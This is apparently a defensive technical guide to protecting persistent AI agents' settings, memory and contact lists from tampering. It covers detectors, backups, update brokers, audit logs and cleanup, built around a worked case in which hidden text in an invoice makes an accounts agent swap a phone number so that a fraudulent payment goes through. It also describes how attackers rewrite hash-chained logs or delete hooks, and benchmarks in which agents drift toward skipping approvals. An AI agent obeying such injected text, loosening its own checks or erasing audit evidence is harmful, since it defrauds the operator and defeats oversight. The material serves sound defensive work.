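If the agent has to keep write access, an operator can try to spot hostile changes afterwards. An integrity checker, such as the long-established program AIDE, records a fingerprint calculated from each file's contents and raises an alert when the fingerprint changes. Chen and colleagues compared AIDE with several other programs, all of which evaluate one whole run at a time.

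| Detector | What triggers an alert | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a settings file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | A system call that matches a rule about settings files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | An unusual pattern of links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
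| Statistics for each kind of work | A write of unusual size or timing | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | Learned from size, timing and similar features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS, a sum of small trees | The same features | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

STIDE monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. It caught every attack but also flagged nearly every normal run, including 26 of the 28 that changed no settings.

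The last three detectors can be applied to only 23 of the 55 attacks, since they need a write whose size can be measured. CART caught 27% of all 55 attacks. The statistical detector compares each write with earlier writes of the same kind to the same file, and raises an alert if its size or timing is at least two standard deviations from the average. Replacing one phone number with another of the same length doesn't change the file's size, so an alert based on size would probably miss it.

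#### How many alerts would be real

AIDE's figures look respectable until one asks how rare attacks are. If p is the share of sessions that are attacks, c the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

If one session in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 sessions include 100 attacks, and AIDE catches about 95 of them. It also flags 53,280 of the 99,900 normal sessions, so only about 1 alert in 560 is real. Real alerts remain rare across the study's 95% interval for AIDE's false positive rate (33% to 73%), at between 1 in 350 and 1 in 780.

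The most selective detectors don't do much better. If real attacks resembled the mix in the study, about 1 in 180 of CART's alerts would be real, and CART would miss almost three quarters of the attacks. A detector as sensitive as AIDE could flag only about one normal session in 1,000 if half its alerts were to be real. A test with 60 normal runs couldn't confirm a rate that low, because a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate near 5%.

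These figures depend heavily on the kind of work the agent does. AIDE flagged every normal run that changed a settings file and no others, so its false positive rate is the share of normal runs that change these files. Across all 236 normal runs, that share was about 15% for coding and 83% for research questions.

An operator can therefore greatly improve an integrity checker by having it watch fewer files. If it watched only the contacts, an accounts agent that changes four supplier records a month would set off 48 alerts a year from legitimate changes. With one attack a year, 1 alert in 49 would be real, and someone could check every alert with a phone call. An alert on Monday would leave three days to check before a Thursday payment.

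The operating system reliably records which process changed a file. Chen and colleagues paired 21 successful attacks with 21 clean runs of the same tasks, and in all 42 they could identify the altered file and trace the write to the agent. This helps an investigator, but it doesn't distinguish attacks from clean runs. Eight of the attacks arrived by chat message or over the network, so the trace had no source file on the machine to lead back to.

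#### Where to keep the fingerprint

A fingerprint can only protect a configuration file if the agent can't rewrite the fingerprint too. NemoClaw's image includes a fingerprint of the configuration file, but by default the agent's account owns it. NVIDIA writes that the fingerprint doesn't protect against tampering in this state, and the software still starts if the fingerprint and the file don't match. Once an administrator owns the fingerprint, a mismatch prevents the software from starting.

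When an operator locks the configuration, NemoClaw can also store the files' fingerprints on the host machine, outside the sandbox. These expose tampering even when an intruder with administrator rights unlocks a file, rewrites it and restores the original permissions. They can't reveal changes made before the lock, so an attacker's number already in the file would be treated as legitimate. NVIDIA advises rebuilding the sandbox before locking to get a known starting point.

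### Backups

Chen and colleagues tested backups kept under the agent's own account and under a separate account. Both sets restored the files after an ordinary attack. When the attack also destroyed every backup it could reach, only those under the separate account survived. In a further test, the separate-account backups restored the exact original contents after all eight attacks.

Some agents' built-in recovery features would fail this test. OpenClaw's *Config basics* describes how the software rejects invalid or destructive changes to its configuration, saves the rejected version, and can restore the last known good version. The software keeps these copies beside the active file, so an agent that can edit that file can presumably delete the copies too.

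Features that restore settings files are meant to undo accidents. An extra allowlist entry is valid, so the software won't reject it, and the version it treats as good may already list the attacker. To protect against attacks, an operator needs backup copies that the agent's account can't write to, stored on another machine or at least under another user.

Restoring a settings file also erases every legitimate update made since the backup. How much is lost depends on what the agent does. Of the 236 normal runs, 86 changed no settings, while agents doing operations work changed about two files per session on average.

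Choosing the right copy is the harder problem, and the study did not address it because the copy to restore was specified for the program. If an attacker changes a number in the contact list on Monday and somebody discovers the false payment on Friday, Tuesday's and Thursday's backups both contain the attacker's number. The operator has to restore a copy from before the change, which means knowing when it happened. Keeping contacts and permissions in separate files from the agent's memory makes restoring less disruptive, because the operator can bring back last week's contact list without discarding a week of the agent's notes.

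### How a hardened platform did against planted settings

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests complete platforms instead of single protections. Its benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 406 tasks, each run in a fresh container with fake passwords that the researchers can trace. They ran it on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five models on each.

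Sixty of the tasks concern settings and memory that last between sessions:

- In 20, the user asks the agent to process an email or document, and the agent saves instructions from it that later make it show passwords in full.
- In 10, a skill writes such instructions into the memory file directly, without involving the model.
- In 20, the user asks the agent to save what it learned while fixing a problem, and the notes end up containing real passwords.
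- In 10, a skill changes the gateway's configuration, for example to switch off approval prompts or remove the login requirement.

The third group involves no attacker, so a third of these tasks measure carelessness with secrets rather than resistance to tampering. The table gives attack success rates for all 60 tasks and for the whole benchmark.

| Model | Settings and memory, OpenClaw | Settings and memory, NemoClaw | Settings and memory, SeClaw | All 406 tasks, OpenClaw | All 406 tasks, SeClaw |
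|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% | 67.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 71.7% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 40.0% | 61.7% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 18.3% | 31.7% | 21.9% | 20.9% |

SeClaw more than halved the overall rate of successful attacks for the two OpenAI models and changed it little for the other three. Part of the improvement comes from features that SeClaw lacks. It doesn't load the plugins that skills can bring with them, which rules out 20 of the benchmark's attacks, and its configuration lacks the settings that six of the ten configuration attacks try to change. These 26 attacks explain only a small part of the improvement for GPT-5.4, where the number of successful attacks fell from 283 to 89, but they could explain all of it for Gemini 3 Flash,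 where the number fell by 25.

On the settings and memory tasks, Opus 4.6 did much worse on SeClaw, where 19 of 60 attacks succeeded, than on OpenClaw, where 6 of 60 did. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't show in the overall figures because SeClaw protected the model well against malicious skills. Niu and colleagues discuss a similar decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been leaving passwords out of its free-text messages. SeClaw makes the model send messages through a form with required fields, and the model filled them with the real passwords. Something similar may have happened to Opus 4.6.

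SeClaw can also audit the agent's memory and roll it back. Averaged over the five models, this feature lowered the success rate of the memory attacks by only about one percentage point. A possible reason, based on Chen and colleagues' argument, is that the agent itself writes the note in the ordinary way in 40 of the 50 memory tasks, so a check for unauthorised edits finds nothing. The average success rate across all 60 tasks fell by about 10 points, from 55.7% to 45.3%, which is equivalent to about six fewer successful attacks.

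None of the three platforms, in the versions Niu and colleagues tested, locked its configuration against changes by the agent, so the benchmark can't measure how well such a lock works. Its results do suggest that an operator should retest after changing either the platform or the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, described earlier, SeClaw completed only about half of its users' legitimate tasks.

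### Sending every change through one gate

Chen and colleagues conclude that an agent should need a separate security decision to update the settings, not just access to the file. They suggest three ways to do this: a trusted program that makes all the changes (an update broker), a set period during which changes are possible, or different permissions for different kinds of settings. They didn't build any of them, but versions of all three exist.

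#### A broker in OpenClaw

OpenClaw already has a broker for its configuration. Agents request lasting changes through a tool, which passes each request to a separate system agent. That agent's only tool carries out a fixed set of operations, such as changing one configuration value or installing a plugin. In a restricted session, the person approving the change must press a button or send a command that names the request, and a plain "yes" in the chat doesn't count. The approval covers only that exact change, and a request expires after 10 minutes if nobody answers it.

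An owner can turn on a setting that requires a person's approval even in sessions with full access. This seems worth doing for any agent that reads messages from strangers.

The broker has gaps that an operator needs to close separately. OpenClaw's change history can include manual edits to the configuration file, so the broker evidently isn't the only way to change it. An agent with unrestricted command-line access could make such an edit itself, unless a sandbox or file lock prevents it. Where a messaging channel has no list of approvers, only a current owner of the agent can approve a change, and the list of owners is part of the configuration. An attacker who gets onto the owner list without going through the broker could approve their own requests.

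The broker also doesn't cover the files where OpenClaw keeps its memory and its description of the owner, which the agent edits directly. OpenClaw lets an owner make the whole folder containing these files read-only inside a sandbox, but then the agent can't edit any of its notes.

A broker should also run under a different account from the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* tested three command-line agents and found that in all three, one process could read another's environment variables, where programs often keep login keys. If the agent and the broker shared an account, the agent might be able to take the broker's credentials and make the change itself.

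#### A maintenance window in NemoClaw

NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability* describes a lock in NemoClaw called "shields". Only an operator on the host machine can raise or lower the shields, so the agent inside the sandbox can't. The operator can record a reason for lowering them and set a timer that raises them again, which limits changes to a set period.

While the shields are down, the agent's account can presumably write to the configuration too, since that is the normal unlocked state. NemoClaw also loosens its network restrictions during this time unless the operator chooses a stricter policy. An attacker who planted an instruction weeks earlier could exploit both. The operator should therefore stop the agent's other work before lowering the shields and always set the timer, because without it the sandbox stays unlocked until somebody remembers to lock it.

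The lock also covers OpenClaw's memory and workspace folders, so while it is on, the agent can't learn, for example, that the company has a new bookkeeper. Chen and colleagues measured the same trade-off.

#### Different rules for different files

Several research designs avoid the trade-off by treating settings and memory differently. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that writing to a file the agent loads automatically amounts to scheduling something for the model to read later. In its design, the files that define the agent's identity and security policy can change only through an offline channel, such as an administrator-signed update. The model may propose entries for long-term memory, but they are accepted only if they pass fixed rules applied outside the model. Temporary task notes expire soon and can't contain permission changes or instructions for later sessions.

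*Parallax* (2026) sets four levels of protection in compiled code that runs before any other check. The agent can neither read nor write its configuration and audit log. It can read its identity files but not change them. Changes to AGENTS.md need a strict check, and changes to the memory file and the owner's profile need at least a lighter one. This order is sensible in general, but Wang, Tu and colleagues planted their false backup address in the owner's profile, so a destination for sensitive files should be protected as strictly as a permission.

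*MemTX* (2026) focuses on memory. It holds each new entry as tentative and checks it before letting the agent treat it as fact. Entries need a further step before the agent can act on them. For example, if a support agent notes that an order qualifies for a refund, the note has to pass that step before it can lead to a refund. The agent can't change the settings that determine how strict the check is. While an entry is under review, MemTX can also hide other entries derived from it. This would help when agents make copies of planted notes, as Yang and colleagues found they did.

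| System | Configuration | Instruction files | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broker, with a person's approval in restricted sessions | Agent can edit | Agent can edit |
| NemoClaw, shields raised | Locked until the operator unlocks it | Locked | Locked |
| Parallax | Agent can't read or write | Read-only or strict check | Lighter check |
| MemTX | Not covered | Not covered | Checked in stages before use |

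A broker should list what an agent may change and refuse everything else. Otherwise, it may not keep up with changes to the configuration, which happened with OpenClaw's earlier guard.

These results support moving the accounts agent's phone numbers, payees and payment limits out of its memory and into a file that another user account owns. The agent would read that file and send any change to a broker. It could still write ordinary notes without approval, as long as the payment software never takes an account number from them.

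## Logging changes and removing an attacker's access

If the accounts agent's operator learns that the contacts file changed on Monday, someone still has to work out whether the finance director bought a new phone or an attacker replaced the number. With a record of who asked for the change and how, they can often do this in a minute. After a false payment, the operator can also use the record to decide how far back to look.

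### What to record about each change

The table shows a useful record for a change to any setting that determines whom the agent trusts or what it may do. In this version of Monday's attack, the real director asks the agent to process an invoice, and hidden text in the invoice gets the agent to replace the director's number.

| What to record | Monday's entry | How the operator can use it |
|---|---|---|
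| Who or what made the change | The accounts agent | To separate the agent's edits from those of staff |
| Channel | The finance director's chat | To find the conversation in which the change happened |
| Token | The agent's own, with write scope | To know which credential to revoke |
| Values before and after | A number ending 0142 became one ending 0977 | To warn the old number, and to restore it |
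| What the agent had just read | An invoice from a new supplier | To find the hidden text |
| Confirmation | None | To see that nobody checked |

Without the invoice, this record would point to the director, because the agent made the change in the director's chat, during a task the director had ordered, and with its usual token.

A log that copies every email the agent reads becomes a second store of confidential mail. The software could instead log each message's identifier and a fingerprint of its contents, and leave the original in the mail system. Some vendors leave content out altogether. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, its agent platform's security log records fields such as the user, agent, tool, session and scopes, but never prompts or tool arguments. When somebody shares a resource, the log also records the recipient and access level. An operator could make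 a similar exception for contacts and payees by logging their old and new values and little else.

### What OpenClaw and Claude Code record

OpenClaw's *Audit records* describes a command that lists which agents ran, which tools they used and how each run ended. OpenClaw's *Configuration* explains that the ledger behind this command is on by default because records that begin after an attack can't show how it happened.

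For Monday's edit, the default ledger would show that the agent ran and that a tool started and finished, but not the old number, the new number or the invoice. OpenClaw's *Audit history* says the ledger does not store tool arguments, filenames or message text. It also warns that "absence of a row proves nothing", since entries can be lost in a crash or when the queue is full.

| Record | On by default? | What it shows | How long it lasts |
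|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw ledger, runs and tools | Yes | A tool ran, when, and whether it succeeded | 30 days, up to 100,000 rows |
| OpenClaw ledger, messages | No | A message arrived or went out, with coded identifiers | The same |
| OpenClaw execution identity | No | Who or what started a run, where OpenClaw can establish it | 30 days |
| Claude Code's configuration-change hook | No | Which settings file changed, and in which session | Depends on the operator's script |

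Each tool action writes two rows, so an agent that performs more than about 1,600 actions a day would reach the row limit before the 30 days are up.

Turning on execution identity helps less where several people share one login token, because OpenClaw then lists the person behind a run as unattributed. Message records would help an investigator work out what happened on Thursday. OpenClaw replaces account and conversation identifiers with codes that stay the same within one installation, so the director's messages would appear under one code until Monday and the attacker's under another. An investigator with access to the database can also test whether a particular account matches a code.

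OpenClaw logs changes to its configuration file separately. A code change titled *fix(config): log config overwrite audits* makes it record the file's path, the backup's location, and fingerprints of the contents before and after an overwrite. The fingerprints show that the file changed, but the operator has to compare the backup with the current file to see what changed. If the record goes only into OpenClaw's dated log files, it disappears after 24 hours unless the operator changes where the log is kept.

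OpenClaw also has a security audit, which is separate from the ledger. It checks the current settings for risky choices, and OpenClaw recommends running it after configuration changes. The audit can warn that a channel is open to everyone, but it probably wouldn't flag one extra phone number on a short allowlist.

Claude Code can run a script, called a hook, whenever a settings file or skill changes during a session, but somebody has to set it up first. Anthropic's example hook logs the time, the kind of settings and the file's path on one line for each change. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, the hook also receives the location of the session's transcript, so it could save a copy of what the agent had been reading.

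When the hook refuses a change, the running session ignores it, but the altered file stays on disk and a later session would presumably load it. Claude Code writes a line to its debug log but doesn't notify the user or the model, so the hook's script has to send its own alert. This hook doesn't cover CLAUDE.md. A different hook can watch that file by name and report changes made by any program, but only after they happen.

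An operator can capture the values before and after a change by adding a third hook, which runs before Claude edits a file and receives the old and new text. It misses edits that Claude makes through the command line, where the hook receives only the command.

An attacker who can edit the user's settings can also delete these hooks. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, Claude Code applies most edits to hooks without a restart. A company can avoid this by putting the hooks in managed settings, which override a user's own files. Anthropic can also deliver those settings centrally, and each copy of Claude Code picks them up when it starts or within the hour. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* lists an option to load no user or project hooks, and identifies requirements.toml as the file for company rules in Codex.

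General monitoring is a weak substitute for logging changes to an agent's settings and contacts. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes a development team that had relied on its cloud platform's existing logging and alarms. Those alarms had protected ordinary applications, which do a fixed set of things. An agent writes and runs new code in response to whatever it reads, so an alarm has much less of a normal pattern to compare its behavior with.

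### Keeping the agent out of its own log

An attacker who can mislead an agent into changing a contact can also mislead it into deleting the evidence. OpenClaw keeps its ledger in the same database as its other stored state, so an agent with enough access to the machine could presumably alter both. Someone with an administrator token can switch the ledger off without touching the database. This takes effect immediately, and OpenClaw never goes back to record what happened while the ledger was off.

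Some agents make alterations visible by chaining the entries. In ZeroClaw's code, published as zeroclawlabs, each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a standard function for calculating fingerprints. Changing Monday's entry changes its fingerprint, which no longer matches the one used in every later entry.

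Hash-chaining a log exposes careless edits. But the hash function is public, so an attacker who can write to the log can change an entry and recalculate the hashes that follow, according to the documentation for waxseal, a Python logging package. They could also delete the most recent entries, and the remaining chain would still be valid.

Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents an attacker from redoing it, as long as they can't read the key. Bernstein, a program that puts agents' actions through an approval gate, therefore keeps its key in a different folder from the log. But that folder is in the user's home directory by default, so an agent running under the same account may be able to read the key.

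It is more reliable to send each entry to another machine as soon as the software writes it, using a login that can add entries but not change or delete them. OpenClaw can export its activity to an outside logging system, but this is off by default. The destination is also a setting, and OSV lists telemetry endpoints (the addresses that receive such data) among the settings that a misled model could change before OpenClaw 2026.4.23. The operator should therefore lock the address as carefully as the contacts. Claude Code ignores most attempts by a project's own files to change where its telemetry goes.

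### Holding requests that depend on a recent change

Monday's edit and Thursday's payment each look ordinary, so a rule has to consider them together. A simple version is to hold any payment or data transfer to a contact that changed in the last seven days. For the accounts agent this is too narrow, because the contact that changed belongs to the person ordering the payment, and the money may go to a supplier whose record hasn't changed for years. The rule should cover every stored setting the request depends on:

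hold the request if t − c(x) < 7 days for any setting x that it relies on

Here t is the time of the request and c(x) is when setting x last changed. For Thursday's payment, the settings include the director's number, the supplier's bank account, the payment limit and the approval setting. The director's number changed three days earlier, so the payment waits until a colleague calls the director on the number in the staff directory. If the attacker had raised the payment limit instead, the same hold would have applied.

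The number of payments held depends on whose record changed. If the agent's 400 invoices a month come evenly from 100 suppliers, each supplier sends about one a week, so with the usual four supplier changes the rule holds about four payments a month. But if the director orders all the payments and gets a new phone, about 90 payments would wait. One successful call should therefore release every payment waiting on that number.

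The rule misses an attacker who waits until the window has passed. A payment ordered eight days after the edit goes through without a check. Lengthening the window to 30 days makes the attacker wait longer, but it also holds about four times as many supplier payments for checking.

The software can close most of this gap by counting from the last confirmation instead of the date of the change. It stores v(x), the last time a person confirmed setting x through an independent channel, and holds a request whenever c(x), the date of the last change, is later than v(x). An unconfirmed number would then stop the first payment however long the attacker had waited, and an honest change would require one call. The software needs to keep both dates with the contact, out of the agent's reach, because a 30-day log would eventually drop the change. OpenClaw's ledger couldn't supply the dates anyway, since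 it doesn't record which contact a tool edited.

Two gaps remain. Someone may have changed the number before the software began recording dates, so the operator should confirm every existing contact once at the start. The attacker may also edit the file directly, leaving c(x) unchanged. Comparing the file with the log daily would reveal this, because the edit would have no matching log entry.

### A daily check of 116 files

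*A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), published by the small company Workloft, describes an agent that runs unattended on a schedule and holds working credentials. Workloft's scanner covers 116 instruction and hook files in 43 code projects. Once a day it calculates each file's fingerprint and compares it with a saved list. It inspects only new or changed files for signs such as encoded blocks of text, commands that download and run a program, or phrases common in prompt injection. If it finds any, it alerts a person, and the file stays in place until that person decides what to do.

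Workloft planted ten test files modelled on three attack campaigns reported that week, and the scanner caught all ten. A first run over the company's 116 real files, with no saved list, flagged three. All three were the company's own security hooks, which mention the same tools that attackers use.

The people who built the scanner also wrote the test, so the planted files probably resembled what the scanner looks for. Even if the files had been a fair sample of real attacks, detecting ten out of ten would be consistent with a true detection rate of about 70%. The 2.6% also isn't comparable with the false positive rates for AIDE and Falco, which are based on whole sessions of normal work. Workloft reports no day-to-day false alarms, because the saved list hides unchanged files, but editing one of those three security hooks would presumably set off another alert.

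The method would have missed Monday's attack on the accounts agent, because the text inspection would find nothing suspicious in an ordinary phone number. An operator who adapts the scanner should have it report every change to files that hold contacts, payees or permissions, and use the text inspection only on instruction files, which change more often and contain more to inspect.

Like NemoClaw's fingerprints, the saved list doesn't help detect changes made before it was created. The check runs daily, so the agent can act on a new file for up to 24 hours before the next run. Workloft partly reduces that risk with a second check, which can refuse a newly downloaded project before any agent reads it.

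### Harmful changes without an attacker

A log may reveal a dangerous change that nobody intended. For example, a director might tell an accounts agent not to ask about small invoices, and the agent might record that the director doesn't want to confirm any payments.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, measured how often ordinary conversation does this to OpenClaw's stored files. They used GPT-5.4 to write 70 everyday conversations of 24 turns each, in English and Chinese, covering five kinds of assistance. They also made four versions of each conversation with a single planted instruction added, for 350 cases including the originals.

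Their harm score is based on what the agent wrote to its files during the conversation. It rises when the new text makes the agent less likely to ask for permission, more willing to use powerful tools, or freer to act alone. Changes to MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md count three times as much as changes to short-term notes. The last column of the table below averages the four versions with a planted instruction.

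| Model | Ordinary conversation | With one planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.54 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 6.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.46 |

The planted instruction made little difference on average, although each model's highest-scoring version was one of the four attacks. Most of the drift came from the ordinary conversation that the attacked versions also contained. The score measures text in files, so it doesn't show how often an agent would later do something harmful. Conversations based on real users' messages also produced drift, so the invented dialogue is less likely to be the cause.

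Xu and colleagues also built a defence called StateGuard. After each interaction, a separate model checks the changes to the stored files and reverses those it classifies as risky. This brought the harm score close to zero with all four models, but it also reversed many harmless edits. The researchers accept this because they put safety first, but it may be unacceptable to an operator whose agent is supposed to learn its users' habits.

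A loosened approval rule is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the record of what the agent read just before the change is more useful. If the agent had read only the director's own chat, the operator can probably fix the problem by restoring the rule and telling the director. The operator should restore the rule whatever the cause, because an attacker can exploit a rule loosened by accident as easily as one they changed.

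### Cleaning up after an attack

Suppose the finance director notices the £40,000 payment on Friday and denies ordering it. The operator should contact the bank, since stopping the agent won't recall the money, and then work in this order:

1. Stop the agent and copy its logs, settings and conversations to another machine.
2. Revoke the attacker's devices, tokens and approved senders one by one.
3. Restore the settings from a copy made before the first change.
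4. Review everything the agent has done since that change.

Deleting the invoice that carried the hidden text stops it from misleading the agent again but does not undo the change to the director's number. Replacing the gateway's login token locks out anyone who was using the old one. Neither step removes anything else the attacker may have left behind.

| Left behind | Why a new gateway token doesn't remove it | What does |
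|---|---|---|
| An extra approved sender | The sender comes in through a messaging app | Deleting the entry from the configuration and the stored approvals |
| A paired device | The device has a token of its own | Removing the device |
| Approval prompts turned off | The choice is a stored setting | Restoring the setting |
| Copies of a planted note | The agent reads them from its own files | Restoring the memory, or finding every copy |
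| A cloud role open to outsiders | The cloud provider never checks the gateway's token | Correcting the role's policy |

#### Stop and copy

The first steps in OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* are to stop the gateway, close it to outside connections and turn off risky chats. A running agent could read the planted text again and undo repairs as the operator makes them. For the same reason, the operator shouldn't ask the agent to clean its own files. Some agents cleaned their files badly in the *Bad Memory* tests.

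The owner needs to copy the logs and the ledger before restarting the gateway, because the ledger deletes expired rows each time the gateway starts. The log files that OpenClaw's guide points to cover only the last 24 hours by default, so Monday's logs would be gone by Friday.

#### Revoke before restoring

An attacker who still has an administrator token can undo the restored settings, so owners need to revoke the attacker's access before restoring them. OpenClaw's guide tells owners to replace the gateway's login, the secrets on any machine that connects to it, and the credentials for messaging services and model providers. A new gateway login takes effect immediately only if it is the same type as the old one. If the owner stores the password in the program's environment instead of the configuration, the gateway has to restart before a new password takes effect.

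That guide has no step for removing paired devices. *Non-owner chat senders could issue device-pairing bootstrap codes*, security firm OffSeq's copy of the advisory on set-up codes, advises reviewing every paired device and removing any the owner doesn't recognise. If the operator can't tell which are genuine, it is safer to remove them all and pair the known ones again. Staff should confirm each device by phone, using numbers from the staff directory.

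#### Restore every copy of the settings

With a record of Monday's change, the operator knows to restore Sunday's copy. Without that record, the operator can open the backups from oldest to newest until the attacker's number appears, then restore the one before it. Built-in backups may not go back far enough. Claude Code, for example, keeps only the five most recent copies of the file that stores its login session, tool connections and trust decisions, so five later writes are enough to remove the last clean version.

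Settings can also be in more places than the operator expects. For each project, Claude Code normally keeps a file of personal settings out of the shared code, and it combines that file's list of permitted actions with the lists in other files. Restoring the project from its shared history would not remove a permission that an attacker had added to that file. Starting a new container may not remove an attacker's changes either, as Eykholt and colleagues found that data on one agent platform persisted between containers.

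Once the configuration is clean, an owner can start OpenClaw in a read-only mode that stops it from changing the configuration. OpenClaw's *Config* explains that this mode depends on the machine's environment, so a configuration change can't switch it off. The database has to stay writable, so new pairing approvals could still appear during the review.

#### Review what the agent did

The review should cover everything since Monday's edit, including work that nobody has complained about. The £40,000 payment may be the only loss, but the attacker could also have read supplier contracts, scheduled a payment for next month or added a contact they haven't used yet. The operator should first look for further changes to settings. If any were made before Monday, Sunday's copy isn't clean and the operator has to go back to an earlier one.

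Records held by other services, such as a bank's list of payments or a mail provider's list of sent messages, are the best evidence because the agent usually can't edit them. They are most useful if the agent has its own accounts. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* explains that Claude Tag, an agent that organisations connect to their other tools, acts through separate service accounts, so each tool's log shows its actions apart from those of staff. If a bookkeeping agent shared the director's bank login, the operator would have to sort its payments from the director's by hand.

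OpenClaw's stored approvals also need checking, because answering "always allow" leaves a standing permission. OpenClaw keeps approvals separate from the ledger. When an operator inspects a run, the receipt for an approval omits the command, so the operator has to look for it in the copied conversations.

Before putting the agent back to work, the operator should test whether the attacker's methods still work by simulating a message from the attacker's former contact entry on a test account, trying to connect with the old token, and attempting a payment above the restored limit. Each attempt should fail or be held for a person's approval.
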